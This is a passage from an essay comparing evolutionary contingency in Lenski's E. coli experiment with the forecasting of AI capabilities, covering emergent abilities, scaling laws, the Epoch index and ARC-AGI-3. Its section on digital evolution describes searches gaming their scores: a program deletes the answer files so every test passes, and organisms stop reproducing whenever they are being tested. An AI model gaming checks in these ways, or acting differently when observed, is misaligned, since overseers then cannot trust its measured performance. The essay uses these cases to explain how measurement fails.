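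Leon and colleagues found that the preparation did not build up steadily. They gave a single copy to strains from throughout the population's history. The copy seemed to raise fitness by about 1% even in the ancestor, but it was harmful in 11 of 23 later strains, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20%.

They conclude that a cell with such a small advantage would at first have lost out to competitors whose mutations gave them larger gains on glucose. Some of those mutations then made citrate use harmful. The ability could spread only after further mutations removed this harm and adaptation to glucose slowed. The flattening of the curve therefore helped make the breakthrough possible, although it might look like a sign that evolution was running out of improvements.

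The wait also depended on the conditions. Taylor's *Similar Data, Different Conclusions* reports that other scientists obtained citrate users sooner by growing *E. coli* differently. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025), Minnich and Hovde, who worked on those experiments, dispute what the long wait shows about the role of history. The experiments fit Christiano's argument that an ability can improve quickly once selection favours it strongly. AI developers can select strongly for an ability they already want, but not for one nobody has thought of.

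### Would evolution run the same way twice?

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. He doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve a second time, even in a million replays. He thought evolution was highly contingent, meaning its outcomes depend on earlier events that need not have happened.

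The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris expects a replay of evolution to give much the same result, with history altering only minor details, according to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*. His main evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits, as octopuses and crows did with intelligence. In a 2010 paper, *Evolution*, he gives the example of the rotating motors that bacteria and archaea, two groups of single-celled organisms, evolved independently and use to swim.

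Contingency requires mutations to interact. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that if a mutation always had the same effect on fitness, whatever came before it, later changes wouldn't depend on earlier ones. These interactions can be strong. In the citrate results, the same genetic change helped some strains and badly harmed others.

Both views can be right at different levels of detail. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviewed many experiments in which several populations evolved under the same conditions. The populations usually resembled one another most in overall fitness, less in their traits and least in their genes. Close relatives were also more likely than distant ones to evolve the same solution. Woodpeckers and aye-ayes, a kind of lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but woodpeckers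 use their beaks and aye-ayes use a long finger. A biologist who knew about the grubs could have predicted that some animal would evolve to eat them, but not when or how.

The citrate replays show the same mixture. Blount and colleagues examined 19 bacteria that had re-evolved the ability to use citrate. All 19 had mutations affecting the same gene, but the mutations activated it in several ways. Eight bacteria had duplicated the DNA around the gene, and no two duplications had the same boundaries.

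For AI, this suggests that separate developers may arrive at similar abilities by different methods, especially when they start from similar systems. But it doesn't help much in predicting when they will do so. Citrate use was possible in principle from the start of Lenski's experiment, yet it took more than 30,000 generations to appear.

### Solutions that nobody planned

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 cases in which evolution run on a computer surprised the researchers who set it up, even though they had chosen the score that decided which candidates reproduced.

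In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or a snake-like way of moving, but they grew tall and rigid and then fell over, which gave them a high speed. In another case, researchers used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program. Their tests checked whether the output was in order, and evolution produced a program that passed by always returning an empty list, which counted as in order.

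Other surprises were real solutions. One team wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so it searched for the fastest way to walk for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that walking without any foot touching the ground was impossible, but evolution produced a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

These results occur because the search uses only the score. A human engineer asked for a creature that moves fast would assume, without being told, that it should keep moving after it falls and that walking means using feet. In the search, any design with a high score can reproduce, whether or not the person who set it up would recognise the design as a solution.

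Among the high-scoring designs, the search tends to find those that are common or easy to reach through small changes. In another case, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved simple two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. Very few combinations of settings produce the textbook solution, which steers by delicate adjustments to the two wheels. A huge number make the robot spin in loops that drift towards the light, which is why many of the evolved robots spun.

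Surprises like these make progress harder to measure. In one program-repair experiment, many programs suddenly got perfect scores although they were still broken. A program had deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the test then gave every program full marks.

Conversely, a test can show no improvement while real ability is rising. Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster by testing every mutant separately and removing those that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing when they received the inputs he used in the test, so they passed it and then reproduced faster outside it.

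Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and chose the best of 90, so we can't use their collection to estimate how often surprises happen. It does show that someone can write all the code for a search, including its scoring rule, and still not foresee what it will find.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Developers of language models can predict one overall measure very well. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and it falls as the computation used for training, C, increases. In its simplest form, the relation is

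loss = a × C^(−b)

where researchers estimate a and b from smaller models. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 11%. Such formulas are called scaling laws.

Researchers can forecast a model's loss without knowing what the model will be able to do. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, models did no better than random guessing until they reached a certain size, after which their scores rose well above chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict these abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. One list contained 137 emergent abilities, according to *Emergence* (2025).

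In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks. Suppose a task requires a ten-digit answer, and researchers give credit only if every digit is correct. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per digit | Completely correct answers |
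|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy per digit improves steadily in this example, but the score for complete answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a 0.1% success rate will probably fail all 100 questions on a test, and so appear to have no ability. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that many apparent jumps disappeared when they used smoother measures or better statistics.

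Their argument is strong evidence that a score can rise suddenly without a sudden change inside the model. Useful abilities may still arrive suddenly. A payment with nine correct digits out of ten in the account number goes to the wrong account, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to the customer. That score rises steeply, though a forecaster who knows the trend in accuracy per digit can predict the rise.

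### Work from 2025 and 2026

Later work has narrowed the dispute but not ended it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a study by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their loss instead of their size. They found that some abilities appeared only when loss fell below a threshold, and that the threshold remained when they used smoother measures. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* concludes that whether a jump is real depends on the task and on how the model learns it, so neither side is right about every case. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows continuous improvement. The answer depends partly on how "emergent" is defined, but forecasters also need to know whether anyone had the finer measure before the jump.

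Smooth overall progress could consist of many small jumps. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes a proposal by Michaud and colleagues that networks learn separate skills one at a time, starting with the most frequently useful. If a model acquires thousands of skills at different times, each can appear abruptly while the average improves smoothly. Lenski's data show the same pattern, with steps in single populations and a smooth average across them. On this view, a steady loss curve is no evidence that any particular skill will arrive gradually.

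Predictions of performance on particular tasks have improved, but they remain less reliable than predictions of loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy on a task often follows a simple power law when researchers control how they train the models. Forecasts across models in general are noisier, partly because post-training can greatly change a model's performance without any change in the computation used for pretraining.

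Some researchers first use computation to predict a model's loss, then use the loss to predict its performance on a task. Errors can grow between these steps, as in the ten-digit example. If a forecaster expects 90% accuracy per digit and the model reaches 95%, the forecast for complete answers is 35%, but the actual accuracy is 60%.

Forecasters can also overestimate new abilities. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) trained statistical models to predict language models' scores on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks. Predictions were more accurate when there were earlier results from similar tasks or similar language models. Overestimates were common, and in several cases the statistical models predicted an emergent ability that did not appear.

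Abilities may also affect one another, as mutations do. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) points out that scaling laws predict overall loss very precisely but don't cover these interactions. This is a serious gap for takeoff forecasts, because an ability might have little effect until a model also gains another, such as noticing its own mistakes.

### A steady index and a sudden rise

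The Epoch Capabilities Index is the closest thing in AI to Lenski's curve of mean fitness. Epoch AI estimates both how capable each model is and how hard each test is, so harder tests can extend the scale as models master the easier ones. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The last gain works out to about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about 14 for the trend since September 2024.

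In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024, at about 15 points a year instead of roughly 8. The index has risen fairly steadily for two years, but extending the earlier rate from GPT-4 gives about 154 for September 2026. That is 13 points too low, or almost a year of progress at the newer rate.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 look very different. This test from the ARC Prize Foundation places AI systems in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best of the leading models scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. The foundation then reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At its usual rate, the index would have risen by about 7 points over those months.

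The two records are compatible. Scores on a test often follow an S-shaped curve, changing slowly near 0% and 100% and rapidly in between. If we treat the ARC-AGI-3 score as a success rate, which is a simplification, the odds of success rose about 86-fold in the four months to July and about fourfold in the next six weeks, roughly tripling every month in both periods. Extending that rate from July would have given a forecast of about 66% for early September, close to the actual 62.7%. But it is easy to choose this curve after seeing the results, and three scores from different models are too few to confirm it.

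Other possible explanations are that developers trained their models for this kind of task once the test was public, or that they found a better method for learning in new surroundings. We could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the same models also improved sharply on unfamiliar tasks that no developer had prepared for.

The score also depends on the software around the model. The 62.7% comes from the standard set-up the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) also reports 99.9% for the same model on the same day, using a set-up with OpenAI's own features for managing the context window. A forecaster could predict the model's ability correctly and still be wrong about the score by 37 points.

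The index is therefore better evidence about the general pace of progress, while ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence about how quickly a particular weakness can disappear. Neither is enough to determine whether progress is discontinuous. The steadiness of the index depends partly on its scale, and nobody knows whether a ten-point gain matters as much in practice at 160 as at 130. Revenue can also grow smoothly while individual abilities arrive in jumps. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, it had no earlier trend against which to measure a discontinuity.

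### What developers can do that evolution couldn't

AI developers have tools that make AI progress more predictable than evolution was, at least for abilities they know how to measure. Natural selection has no means of forecasting, but developers can test a model throughout its training and save copies at each stage. They can predict some of a large model's results from smaller ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. They can also repeat a training run with different data to find out what produced an ability.

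Developers can also keep an idea alive before it becomes useful. A bacterium with a 1% advantage from citrate was likely to die out when its competitors had larger advantages on glucose. A company can fund a method that does slightly worse than its main product if researchers expect the method to improve. However, competition may discourage such funding, which would increase the chance of the late and sudden discoveries that worry Ngo.

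But Lenski's laboratory had most of the same tools. It could measure fitness, keep old strains and rerun evolution, and its researchers knew the liquid contained citrate. The replays showed when the ability had become possible, but only after it had appeared. Repeating the largest AI training runs would also be extremely expensive, so developers can run such replays mainly on smaller models, which may lack the ability.

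A new ability can also change the trend that forecasters were using. The fitness curve described adaptation to glucose, so it became a poor guide once the population gained a second, larger food supply. AI that could do research without human help might similarly change the trend in AI progress, and we can't use the past record of a general index to predict when that will happen.

There may be some warning. The weak citrate users were present for about 1,500 generations, or seven months in the laboratory, before their descendants took over. Researchers might have found them by trying to grow samples on citrate alone. AI developers can look for weak early forms of an ability in the same way, but they have to know which ability to look for.
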